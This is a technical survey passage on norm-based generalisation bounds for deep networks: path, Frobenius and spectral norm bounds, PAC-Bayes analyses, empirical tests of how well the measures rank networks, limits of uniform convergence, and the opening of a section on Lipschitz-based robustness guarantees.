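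Rademacher complexity can grow from one layer to the next, as Neyshabur and colleagues show with two functions whose values on three inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If the random signs are (+1, +1, −1), the signed sum of each function's values is 0. The next layer can take half of the first function minus half of the second, which gives (0.5, −0.5, 0), and ReLU turns this into (0.5, 0, 0), whose signed sum is 0.5. Averaged over all choices of signs, the complexity rises by a twelfth. Peeling therefore cannot avoid an exponential factor for ReLU networks as long as it works on the Rademacher complexity directly. For per-unit ℓ1 limits, the factor of 2 disappears if the activation satisfies σ(−z) = −σ(z), because negating a unit's incoming weights then negates its output, which makes the absolute value unnecessary.

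### Fitting any labels with small norms

When 1/p + 1/q is below 1, the width factor is unavoidable. Neyshabur and colleagues show this by building networks that can label a set of points in every possible way (shattering) with a margin of at least 1.

The points are the m = 2ⁿ inputs whose n coordinates are each +1 or −1. The first hidden layer has one unit for each point. Its weights have the same signs as that point's coordinates, and a bias keeps the unit at zero on all other points. The output unit gives each hidden unit a weight of +1 or −1 to match its point's target label. The product of the two layers' norms is about m^(1/p + 1/q), up to logarithmic factors.

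Replacing a unit with h copies of itself and averaging them in the layer above, with a weight of 1/h each, does not change the function. Under a per-unit ℓ2 limit, each copy has the same norm as the original, but the averaging unit has a norm of only √(h · 1/h²) = 1/√h. With 10,000 copies, the norm product falls by a factor of 100, and each further layer allows another reduction of this size. Sufficiently wide networks with three or more layers can therefore shatter any number of points with an arbitrarily small norm product.

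Averaging lowers the norm product whenever 1/p + 1/q < 1. Per-unit norms with p above 1 and overall norms (p = q) with p above 2 therefore do not limit capacity in networks with more than two layers unless the width is limited separately. The per-unit ℓ1 norm still limits capacity because averaging does not lower it: h weights of 1/h have an ℓ1 norm of exactly 1.

The construction also gives a lower bound on capacity for the norms that do control it. Networks with a norm product of M can shatter at least about √M points, whereas the upper bound on the number of examples needed grows as M². The gap is wide, but both bounds grow exponentially with depth d if every layer has the same norm c > 1, since M is then c^d.

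### From an exponential factor to the square root of depth

The shattering argument does not explain the additional factor of 2^(d−1), which multiplies M. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, removed most of it by peeling inside an exponential. Let Z be the best correlation Σ s_i f(x_i) that any network in the class achieves for a given toss of the coins. For any positive λ, Jensen's inequality gives

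E[Z] ≤ (1/λ) · log E[exp(λZ)].

Each round of peeling still costs a factor of 2, but these factors now accumulate inside the logarithm, where log 2^d is only d·log 2. Let F be the product of the limits on the layers' Frobenius norms, and let S = F·√(Σ‖x_i‖²), which is at most FR√m. After all the layers are gone,

m · Rad ≤ (d log 2)/λ + λS²/2 + S.

The first term is the cost of the factors of 2. The other two bound the linear problem that remains, S being its average and λS²/2 the price of the exponential. The best choice is λ = √(2d log 2)/S, which gives

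Rad ≤ (√(2d log 2) + 1) · FR/√m.

At depth 10, the leading factor is about 4.7, compared with 512 before. The proof requires an activation with the rescaling symmetry and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, such as ReLU. The theorem covers single-output networks, but the argument extends to several outputs followed by a Lipschitz loss.

Golowich and colleagues prove a similar bound for per-unit ℓ1 norms, with a factor of 2√(d + 1 + log n). Like the older ℓ1 bound, it holds for layered ReLU networks with a limited path norm. For the 50,000 images and path norm of 1 above, it gives 0.039, compared with 13.5 from the older bound.

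These theorems fix a limit on the norm in advance, but a network's norm is not known until training ends. The usual remedy is to prove the bound for a series of limits, each twice the previous one, and then use the smallest limit that the network's norm does not exceed. This adds only a small logarithmic term to the bound.

### What depth independence costs

Even a bound that grows as √d, where d is the depth, is loose for some classes of networks. The function ReLU(w·x), with ‖w‖ at most F, can also be written as a chain of d layers with one unit each, whose norms multiply to at most F. The class of functions is the same at every depth, so an ideal bound for it would not depend on d.

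Golowich and colleagues obtain such a bound under two further assumptions. The product of the Frobenius norms must stay below F however deep the network is, and the product of the spectral norms must be at least some Γ > 0. A matrix's Frobenius norm is at least as large as its spectral norm, and the two are equal only if the matrix has rank 1, meaning all its outputs are multiples of a single vector. Across the layers, the ratios of Frobenius to spectral norm multiply to at most F/Γ, so in a network with many layers at least one ratio must be close to 1.

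Replacing that layer with its best rank-1 approximation barely changes the output. The network then passes all its information through a single number at that layer, and everything above it is a Lipschitz function of one variable, which adds little capacity. What counts is the depth of the part below. Among the first r layers one can always find a layer for which the replacement changes the output by at most an amount proportional to √(log(F/Γ)/r). A larger r makes this error smaller but leaves a deeper network underneath, and the best compromise is r of about √m. For a margin of ρ, and ignoring factors logarithmic in m, the complexity is then at most of order

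(FR/ρ) · √(log(F/Γ)) / m^(1/4).

The bound now falls with the fourth root of m, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples instead of 4. It improves on √(d/m) only if d exceeds about √m·log(F/Γ), which for 50,000 examples means more than 200 layers. Golowich and colleagues call the assumption on the norms "quite restrictive in practice", since a Frobenius norm of 2 in every layer already makes F equal to 2^d.

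Two later papers work on the same problem. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) replaces the depth under the square root with a sum of one term per layer. Each term is at most 1, so the sum can be much smaller than the depth. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) needs a limit on the Frobenius norm of only the first layer and on the spectral norms of the rest, and its bound does not depend on width. However, the function class on which this result builds needs a number of examples exponential in B²/ε², where B is the norm limit and ε the desired accuracy.

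### Spectral norms and distance from a reference

The product of spectral norms is never larger than the product of Frobenius norms, and it also bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, so a capacity bound based on it would connect directly to adversarial sensitivity. On its own, though, it does not limit capacity independently of width. Golowich and colleagues prove that the complexity of networks with limited spectral norms can be as large as √h times the norm product times R/√m, up to a constant. (For more than one layer, their construction uses an activation that acts on several units jointly, unlike ReLU.)

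Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, therefore multiply the product by a correction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin ρ > 0 satisfy

error on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most ρ) + Õ( RC/(ρ√m) + √(log(1/δ)/m) ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, including the logarithm of the width. The spectral complexity C is

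C = Π‖W_i‖ · ( Σ (‖W_i − M_i‖₂,₁ / ‖W_i‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

Here ‖W_i‖ is the spectral norm, and ‖·‖₂,₁ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. One must choose the reference matrices M_i before seeing the training data. The activations must be Lipschitz and map 0 to 0.

The product Π‖W_i‖ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and dividing it by the margin ρ removes the effect of the output's scale, as in a normalised margin. A larger ρ shrinks this ratio but raises the share of training examples that fall short of the margin, and the user can choose the ρ that gives the best compromise after training.

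The correction measures how far the weights have moved from the reference, relative to their size. Bartlett and colleagues suggest a reference of zero for AlexNet and the identity matrix for residual networks, whose layers add a change to their input. The reference does not affect the product of spectral norms, so a network whose weights have hardly moved can still have a large C if its layers strongly magnify their inputs.

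With references of zero, the small network f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁) has a product of about 11.3 and a correction of about 3.1, so C is about 35. Zero references also make each ratio in the correction at least 1, so the correction at depth d is at least d^(3/2), or about 32 for 10 layers. Golowich and colleagues point out that the bound becomes trivial once the depth reaches the order of m^(1/3), even if the other factors cancel. For m = 50,000 examples, that is about 37 layers, ignoring constants.

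### The covering argument

The proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite list. A cover at scale ε is a list of functions such that every network in the class is within ε of some entry on the training data, and the covering number is the length of the shortest such list.

Suppose the data entering a layer of width h have total Euclidean norm b, and the layer's weights have ‖W‖₂,₁ at most a. Then W can be written as a weighted average of very simple matrices from a fixed collection of about 2h². Picking k of them at random and averaging gives an error of about ab/√k, so k = a²b²/ε² picks are enough for an error of ε. There are at most (2h²)^k ways to pick them, so the logarithm of the covering number is about (a²b²/ε²)·log(2h²). This argument, the Maurey sparsification lemma, is why width enters only through a logarithm.

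For the whole network, errors in one layer pass through all later layers, which multiply them by at most their spectral norms. Suppose layer i contributes a share α_i of the total error ε. The logarithm of its covering number is then proportional to

(Π‖W_j‖)² · (a_i/‖W_i‖)² / (α_i² ε²),

where a_i limits the layer's distance from its reference. The covering numbers of the layers multiply, so their logarithms add up. The sum is smallest if α_i is proportional to (a_i/‖W_i‖)^(2/3), and this choice produces the unusual exponents 2/3 and 3/2 in C. A standard inequality, Dudley's entropy integral, then converts covering numbers at all scales into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

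Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound that contains the product of spectral norms but not the correction. Any bound that uses only the norms of individual layers must therefore include that product, but it may be possible to improve the correction.

### True and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested whether C reflects how hard a task is by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and again with random ones, using plain stochastic gradient descent without normalisation or regularisation. The product of spectral norms closely followed the difference between test and training error. It kept growing after that difference levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed the growth.

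The raw margins had similar distributions for true and random labels. After division by the spectral complexity and the scale of the data, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones, which is necessary for the bound to distinguish the two cases. The normalised margins were far larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, consistent with MNIST's reputation as an easy dataset. With random labels, the MNIST margins were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Adding weight decay did not visibly change the margins.

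The comparison is less convincing for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Its normalised margins were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, although its labels do carry information about the images. A small normalised margin therefore does not imply that the labels are meaningless. The small margins are still consistent with the network's large test error on CIFAR-100.

Bartlett and colleagues also added uniform noise of scale 0.15 to CIFAR-10 images. The noise changed the predicted label 5.86% of the time for the 100 images with the lowest margins, and 0.04% of the time for images with high margins. They describe the margin as the distance an input must move before its label changes, but the margin guarantees a distance only after division by a Lipschitz constant. Random noise is also a much weaker test than a perturbation in the worst direction, which an attacker would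 choose.

### How much weight noise a network tolerates

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derived a similar bound by analysing how much random noise a network can tolerate in its weights. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of classifiers with randomly drawn weights by their training error plus a term that grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the weights is from a prior distribution fixed before training.

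If the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the classifier adds noise drawn from the same Gaussian to its trained weights w, the KL divergence between the noisy weights and the prior is ‖w‖²/(2σ²). Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A network that tolerates more noise allows a larger σ, which makes this term smaller.

A short argument carries the result over to the network without noise. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every score by less than ρ/4 on every allowed input. The difference between two scores then changes by less than ρ/2. A new input that the trained network misclassifies therefore has a margin below ρ/2 in the noisy network, and a training example with a margin above ρ keeps a margin above ρ/2. Applying the PAC-Bayes bound to the noisy network at margin ρ/2 gives

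error on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most ρ) + 4·√( (‖w‖²/(2σ²) + log(6m/δ)) / (m − 1) ).

It remains to find the largest σ that the network tolerates. If the noise matrix U_i in each layer has a spectral norm of at most ‖W_i‖/d, the output changes by at most

e · R · Π‖W_i‖ · Σ(‖U_i‖/‖W_i‖).

Each layer contributes its relative noise times the Lipschitz bound of the whole network. The constant e ≈ 2.72 covers the combined effect of noise in several layers, since (1 + 1/d)^d is at most e. With probability at least 1/2, all the noise matrices have spectral norms of at most σ√(2h·log(4dh)), and this step brings the width into the bound. Choosing σ so that the output changes by at most ρ/4 gives a capacity term of order

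(R/ρ) · Π‖W_i‖ · d · √( h·log(dh) · Σ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖² ) / √m.

The proof assumes that all layers have the same spectral norm, and any ReLU network can be rescaled to satisfy this. The prior must not depend on the trained weights, so Neyshabur and colleagues prove the bound for each value of σ in a grid and combine the results.

Up to logarithmic factors, the PAC-Bayes bound is never better than Bartlett and colleagues' bound, because the lengths of a layer's h weight vectors add up to at most √h times its Frobenius norm. The two bounds agree when the layers are alike and the units' incoming weight vectors all have the same length. The PAC-Bayes proof is much shorter and easier to modify. It also shows that the product of spectral norms appears in theories of both generalisation and robustness because it limits the effect of both noise in the weights and changes to the input.

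### Low rank and uneven noise

Products of Frobenius norms can hide an exponential dependence on depth. If each weight matrix in a network of depth d has r singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to zero, then each matrix has spectral norm 1 but Frobenius norm √r. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* that the number of examples the Frobenius bound requires then grows as r^d.

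Their own bound takes advantage of low rank instead. They have reason to expect it, because weight decay favours low rank in deep linear networks, which have no activations. If such a network multiplies its input by a matrix A overall, the smallest sum of squared weights that achieves this is

d · Σ σ_i(A)^(2/d),

where σ_i(A) are the singular values of A. With two layers this is twice the sum of the singular values. As d grows, each non-zero term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the rank of A. Other work finds a similar tendency in networks with activations under specific conditions.

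Ledent and colleagues measure each layer by the sum of the p-th powers of its singular values, which approaches the rank as p goes to zero. At that end of the range, and ignoring logarithms, their capacity term is

√( (d/m) · Σ rank(W_i)·(h_i + h_(i−1)) ),

where h_i is the width of layer i. For larger p the bound behaves more like the spectral ones, and the product of spectral norms enters with the power p/(p + 2), which is 1/2 at p = 2. The theorem holds for all choices of p at once, so one can choose the best p for each layer after training. It assumes a bounded loss that is Lipschitz in the scores. An extension replaces the worst-case product over the lower layers with the size that the activations there actually reach.

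When p is near 0, the bound hardly depends on the size of the weights. It can therefore be small even for a network whose output changes steeply with its input, so it is a weak indicator of adversarial sensitivity.

The original PAC-Bayes proof adds the same amount of noise to every weight, although a trained network usually tolerates far more noise in some directions than in others. In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the noise vary. They describe the network's response to weight noise with a sensitivity matrix, then minimise the KL divergence while keeping the output within the margin. The best noise distribution has a closed form in terms of that matrix. Depending on the structure assumed for the matrix, such as diagonal, low-rank or the repeating patterns typical of convolutions, the method reproduces earlier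 PAC-Bayes bounds or gives new ones. Yi and colleagues report that the new bounds are comparable to existing ones or tighter. They also avoid estimating the spectral norm of a random matrix, which they regard as a source of slack in earlier proofs.

### Comparing the bounds

The table lists each bound's factors other than the input size and the margin, omitting constants and logarithms. The depth factors in the spectral rows assume that all layers are alike.

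| Bound | Norm or rank | Width factor | Depth factor | Decrease with m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues, path norm | ℓ1 path norm | none | 2^(d−1) | 1/√m |
| Golowich and colleagues, Frobenius | product of Frobenius norms | none | √d | 1/√m |
| Golowich and colleagues, depth-independent | product of Frobenius norms | none | none | 1/m^(1/4) |
| Bartlett and colleagues | product of spectral norms, times the ratio of ‖W‖₂,₁ to the spectral norm | none | d^(3/2) | 1/√m |
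| Neyshabur and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | product of spectral norms, times the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm | √h | d^(3/2) | 1/√m |
| Ledent and colleagues, p near 0 | square root of the rank | √h | d | 1/√m |

A bound without an explicit width factor can still grow with width because its norm can. For example, if all h units in a layer have incoming weight vectors of the same length, ‖W‖₂,₁ is √h times the Frobenius norm.

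The table compares the sizes of the bounds for a network with 10 layers of 1,000 units. Each weight matrix has r singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to zero, all units have incoming weights of the same length, and R and ρ are both 1. Each bound then has the form K/√m, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The last row is the VC-dimension bound, for which K is about dh.

| Value of K | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 1,000 |
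|---|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | 3.2 | 320,000 | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Spectral bounds (covering and PAC-Bayes) | 1,000 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Rank bound | 450 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| VC dimension | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A bound is informative only if m is larger than K². At rank 10, this requires about 2 million examples for the rank bound, 10 million for the spectral bounds, 100 million for the VC dimension and 100 billion for the Frobenius product. The Frobenius product gives by far the best bound at rank 1, but at full rank the VC dimension gives a better bound than any of the norms. The spectral bounds improve on the VC dimension only below rank 100. This agrees with a general condition that Neyshabur and colleagues derive in their PAC-Bayes paper, that the Frobenius norm must be well below √(h/d) times the spectral norm. Norm-based bounds therefore improve on the VC dimension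 only if training produces weight matrices that are far from random.

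## How the bounds fare on trained networks

The usefulness of a norm-based bound depends on the norms that training produces. There are three separate questions to answer: whether the bound is below 1, so that it guarantees something about the error rate; whether it ranks networks correctly, with larger values for networks with larger generalisation gaps; and whether changing the norm changes the gap. A bound that is too large by the same factor of a million for every network still ranks them perfectly. A measure can also rank networks well without influencing the gap, if something else, such as depth, affects both.

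### A path-norm bound for ImageNet networks

The early path-norm bounds did not cover the image networks used in practice, such as residual networks (ResNets), which combine skip connections, pooling units, biases and many outputs. Gonon and colleagues therefore replaced the stack of layers with a general graph whose edges never form a loop. Each unit applies ReLU, passes on its weighted sum unchanged, or outputs the k-th largest of its inputs. A skip connection is then another edge, average pooling is a sum with equal weights, and max-pooling is the case k = 1. The framework still does not cover the attention mechanism of language models.

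The output is still a sum over active paths if we count a path through a max-pooling unit as active only when it comes from the input the unit selects. The path norm therefore still bounds how much the output can change when each input coordinate changes by a given amount.

The capacity proof adapts the exponential peeling of Golowich and colleagues. A general graph has no layers to peel, and the only limit is a single number φ for the path norm of the whole network. Gonon and colleagues first rescale each unit's incoming weights to a common size, then peel off the units in groups according to their type. If no input coordinate exceeds B in absolute value, with B at least 1, the generalisation gap in the loss, averaged over draws of the training set, is at most

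(4BLφ/√m) · √( d·log((3 + 2P)K) + log((3 + 2P)/(1 + P) · n·k) ).

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is √2 for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. P is the number of kinds of pooling unit, K is the largest number of inputs to any pooling unit, and n and k are the numbers of network inputs and outputs. The path norm sums over the paths to all outputs. Depth d appears only inside a square root, as in the best earlier bounds for layered networks.

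Gonon and colleagues evaluated the bound for ResNets on ImageNet, which has about 1.27 million training images. The bound's factors other than L and φ come to 0.088 for ResNet-18 and 0.23 for ResNet-152. The training loss is typically between 1 and 2, so the bound would be informative for ResNet-18 if the path norm were at most about 10.

The path norm of a standard trained ResNet-18 is 1.3 × 10³⁰. Multiplying the factors gives a bound of about 1.6 × 10²⁹ for a quantity of order 1. For ResNet-34 and deeper versions, the calculation exceeded the single-precision maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The corresponding bound on classification error, which replaces L with 2/ρ and adds the share of training examples with margin at most ρ, was also uninformative for every choice of ρ.

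Much of the excess comes from adding absolute values over an enormous number of paths. A max-pooling unit with nine inputs passes on only one of them, but the path norm counts all nine. The ℓ2 path norm of the same ResNet-18 is only 250, because N paths of equal size have an ℓ1 norm √N times their ℓ2 norm. But a bound based on the ℓ2 path norm must also depend on width, because the averaging construction of Neyshabur and colleagues makes this norm arbitrarily small in wide networks that fit any labels.

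Sparse networks have far fewer paths. Gonon and colleagues trained ResNet-18, then repeatedly removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained it. Each round reduced the path norm by a factor of roughly 3 to 10, and after 19 rounds it was about 10¹⁷. For the first 11 rounds the sparse networks had better test accuracy than the dense one, so good accuracy does not require a path norm of 10³⁰. Even after 19 rounds, the bound was still about 16 orders of magnitude too large to be useful.

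### Ranking networks by their generalisation gap

A bound this loose could still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether more than 40 measures do so in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven training choices: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Three settings for each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Repetitions and a second dataset, the house-number images of SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000.

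Jiang and colleagues trained each network until its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 and discarded the few that never did. Without this common stopping point, the training loss alone could have predicted much of the difference in test error. They also folded the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights before computing any measure.

The basic score is Kendall's τ. Each pair of networks contributes +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller one, and τ is the average over all pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and a random one 0 on average. A τ of 0.37 means that about 69% of pairs are in the right order.

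A high τ can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that follows depth perfectly and otherwise guesses at random would score τ = 0.362. They therefore added a second score, Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in a single training choice and gives all seven choices equal weight. The depth-only measure gets a Ψ of 0.11. For comparison, ranking the networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a τ of 0.714 and a Ψ of 0.487.

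| Measure, CIFAR-10 | τ | Ψ | Score when only depth varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound, reference zero | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Frobenius distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.297 | 0.117 | −0.909 |
| Norm of all parameters | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 | −0.553 |
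| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Sum of squared Frobenius norms, layers balanced | 0.418 | 0.378 | 0.913 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |

The spectral bound ranked the networks worse than chance for all seven choices, most clearly for depth. Deeper networks generalised better in this collection, but multiplying more spectral norms usually gives a larger product. The average score over the other six choices is still −0.36, so depth is not the whole explanation. Using the initial weights as the reference, as some theories recommend, made the result slightly worse (τ = −0.576).

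The product of Frobenius norms fails for a narrower reason, which is how it depends on depth. If one rescales the layers to have equal Frobenius norms without changing their product, the sum of the squared norms is d times the d-th root of the squared product, where d is the depth. At a fixed depth, this sum therefore ranks networks exactly as the product does, but it grows much less with depth. That difference alone raises τ from −0.297 to 0.418. Frobenius norms therefore do carry information about the gap, but multiplying them over layers, as the bounds do, gives depth the wrong effect.

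The path norm scored above zero for all seven choices in the main results, although the appendix lists −0.190 for dropout. Its average over the six choices other than depth is 0.21, so it does more than track depth. On SVHN its τ was 0.563, compared with −0.616 for the spectral bound. But Jiang and colleagues used the ℓ2 path norm, and the capacity bound of Gonon and colleagues uses the ℓ1 version, so the path norm's good ranking is not direct evidence for that bound.

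The best measure in the table is a network's sensitivity to changes in its weights. It is the inverse of the largest change, relative to the size of each weight, that keeps the training error below 10% even in the worst case. This sensitivity is related to the weight noise in PAC-Bayes bounds, but it does not limit the effect of changes to the input.

### Looking for the failures behind the average

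*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that an average can hide systematic failures. It argued that a theory that explains generalisation should work for every change in its scope, and so looked at each measure's worst result.

Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the learning rate, width, depth and training set size. Each test compared two settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of 2 against a depth of 3. Ten training runs per setting gave 100 pairs of networks, and the sign-error is the share of pairs that a measure ranks in the wrong order by generalization gap. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in the gap was within the measurement noise. This left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width, because width hardly affected the gap in such large networks.

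Across 1.6 million rankings, each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it ranked every pair wrongly. This test is severe because a single bad comparison is enough to fail it. It is appropriate for a measure that is claimed to explain generalisation fully, but a measure that fails can still be a useful rough guide. On average, the path norm again did well and the spectral measures did poorly, and norm-based measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the others did.

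The results for depth disagree with those of Jiang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average when depth changed. Most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout, while none of the networks here did, and the two studies covered different ranges of settings. The path norm's score of 0.934 for depth may therefore be specific to the networks in the earlier study.

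### Does changing the norm change the gap?

Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine to show how a bound can be correct without identifying a cause. For this model, the bound on the error grows with the norm of the learned weights. Multiplying those weights by ten after training makes the bound ten times larger but leaves the predictions, and therefore the error, unchanged. The norm is informative only because training finds the smallest weights that achieve a margin of 1 on the data. Dividing the norm by the margin removes this problem, but it does not remove the effect of rescaling individual units in a deep network.

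A more meaningful experiment changes the norm during training, for instance with a penalty. Jiang and colleagues point out two difficulties. The penalty may make optimisation harder, and the training algorithm may already favour small norms by itself, in which case adding the penalty has little effect even if the norm matters. (Experiments with such penalties belong with the training methods discussed later.)

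In their data, more dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap but increased several of the norms. A smaller gap therefore does not require a smaller norm, at least for those measures.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much information a measure adds about the generalization gap when up to two of the training choices are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the spectral bound scored 0.036, the path norm 0.024 and relative sharpness 0.054. The spectral bound scored higher than the path norm because the score ignores whether a measure rises or falls with the gap, so a measure that consistently ranks networks in the wrong order still counts as informative. Most of the spectral bound's information came from network depth. None of these scores establishes that the norm itself causes the gap.

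### When uniform convergence fails

The Rademacher and covering bounds rely on uniform convergence, which requires that, for most training samples, every function in a class has an error on the sample close to its error on new data. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) proves that such a bound can remain loose even when the class is restricted to the networks that training finds. In the paper's examples, gradient descent finds only classifiers with test error below a small ε, yet uniform convergence over exactly those classifiers gives a bound larger than 1 − ε on the gap between training and test error.

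A linear classifier illustrates how this can happen. Suppose each input consists of one coordinate equal to the label y and a noise vector z of 100,000 independent Gaussian coordinates, with an average squared length of 2,000. Training on m = 1,000 examples takes one gradient step from zero on a linear loss, which gives the weights Σ y_i x_i.

- **New inputs.** The label coordinate contributes 1,000 to the margin. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 200, so the classifier is almost always right.
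- **Training inputs with z replaced by −z.** The label coordinate still contributes 1,000, but the learned weights contain the original noise vector, which now contributes −2,000. The margin is about −1,000, so the classifier gets almost every one of these inputs wrong.

The noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original. For nearly every sample, the class therefore contains the classifier learned from the reversed sample, which misclassifies almost all of the original sample but has almost no error on new data. Any uniform bound on the difference between training and test error must be close to 1, although the learner generalises very well.

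Nagarajan and Kolter were also guided by the observation, as Dziugaite and colleagues summarise it, that some leading bounds grow with the training set size m while the actual error of trained networks shrinks. A bound of the form K/√m does this if the norm factor K grows faster than √m. Dziugaite and colleagues found the same growth in some bounds based on Frobenius norms, but mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Most of the measures they tested correctly predicted the effect of more data. Gonon and colleagues saw no clear trend in the ℓ1 path norm of ResNets as the training set grew. Some bounds therefore have this defect, but norms do not always grow this way with more data.

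*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why Nagarajan and Kolter's theoretical result is compatible with the fact that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. Learnability concerns a whole learning problem, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter consider one algorithm on one distribution, which can succeed without uniform convergence.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that, despite this result, uniform convergence may still work if gradient descent runs with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The result also concerns only two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between the error on new data and the sample error in both directions. A one-sided bound would only need to limit how far the error on new data can exceed the sample error. Such a bound holds trivially in the example, but only because every classifier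 in the class already has a small error on new data, which is what needed explaining.

### Test error plotted against the norm

Norms can be informative about test error even where these bounds fail. In double descent, test error first falls and then rises as a model gets more parameters, peaks when the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the curve with the ℓ2 norm of the learned weights on the horizontal axis, using linear regression and random-features models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer stays at random values.

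The second descent disappears when test error is plotted against the norm instead of the number of parameters. With fewer parameters than examples, the test error still follows a U-shape as the norm increases. With more parameters, it rises with the norm, almost linearly if regularisation is weak. Near the peak, few solutions fit the noisy data, and they may need large weights. Adding parameters past the peak gives the learner more solutions to choose from, including ones with smaller norms, so the norm falls.

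However, the norm alone does not determine the test error. A model with few parameters and one with many can have the same norm, and the larger model has the lower test error. Wang and colleagues state that they do not claim the ℓ2 norm is the best measure of capacity. Their theory covers only models that are linear in the trained weights, so it does not settle which norm to use for a deep network.

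### Non-vacuous bounds by other means

Bounds below 1 exist for large networks, but they usually apply to a simplified or randomised version. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reviews three ways to obtain them. PAC-Bayes methods train a distribution over networks to stay close to a prior. Model compression methods search for a network that a short code can describe. Sample compression methods use a predictor that can be reconstructed from a small part of the training set, and test it on the rest. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the formula used in the paper adds a penalty of about 0.09 to the error on the remaining examples if 100 examples determine the predictor, and about 0.22 if 1,000 do.

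Their own method extends such guarantees to an unmodified network f. It trains a simpler surrogate h that has a good bound and imitates f. Whenever f makes a mistake, either h makes a mistake too or the two disagree, so

error of f ≤ error of h + share of inputs on which f and h disagree.

Measuring disagreement requires no labels, only inputs not used in training, and a small correction accounts for the finite sample size. If the bound for h is 12% and the corrected disagreement is 5%, then f's error is at most 17%. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to networks including a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2 on product reviews, and report much tighter bounds than earlier computable ones for unmodified networks.

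The weights of f do not appear in this bound, so it can certify a network with very large norms, but it does not explain why that network generalises. Because the disagreement is measured on ordinary inputs, the guarantee does not cover inputs that an attacker has changed.

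## From small norms to a guaranteed radius of robustness

Whether or not a weight norm predicts test error, it limits how far a network's output can move when its input moves. The argument that small norms protect a classifier from adversarial perturbations has three steps:

- If the norms of the layers are small, the network's global Lipschitz constant is small.
- If the global Lipschitz constant is small, the local constant near every input is small too.
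- If the local constant near an input is small compared with the margin there, no small perturbation changes the prediction.

All three steps are provable, and together they give a guaranteed radius of robustness around each input, based on the weight norms and a margin. The converse does not hold, so a network with large norms is not necessarily fragile.

### Multiplying the layers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and also proposed the simplest bound on a network's sensitivity. Suppose the input to a layer changes by r. The biases cancel when we subtract the old output from the new one, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the layer's output changes by at most ‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖·‖r‖. This change is the input change of the next layer. After d layers,

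‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_d‖ · … · ‖W_1‖ · ‖δ‖.

The factors are spectral norms for Euclidean lengths. For ℓ∞ perturbations, they are ℓ∞ operator norms, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) explains.

Pooling layers need their own factor. Szegedy and colleagues use a factor of 1 for max-pooling, which is correct if the pooling windows do not overlap. If an input can fall into up to n windows, changing it can affect up to n outputs. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that a factor of √n is enough in this case.

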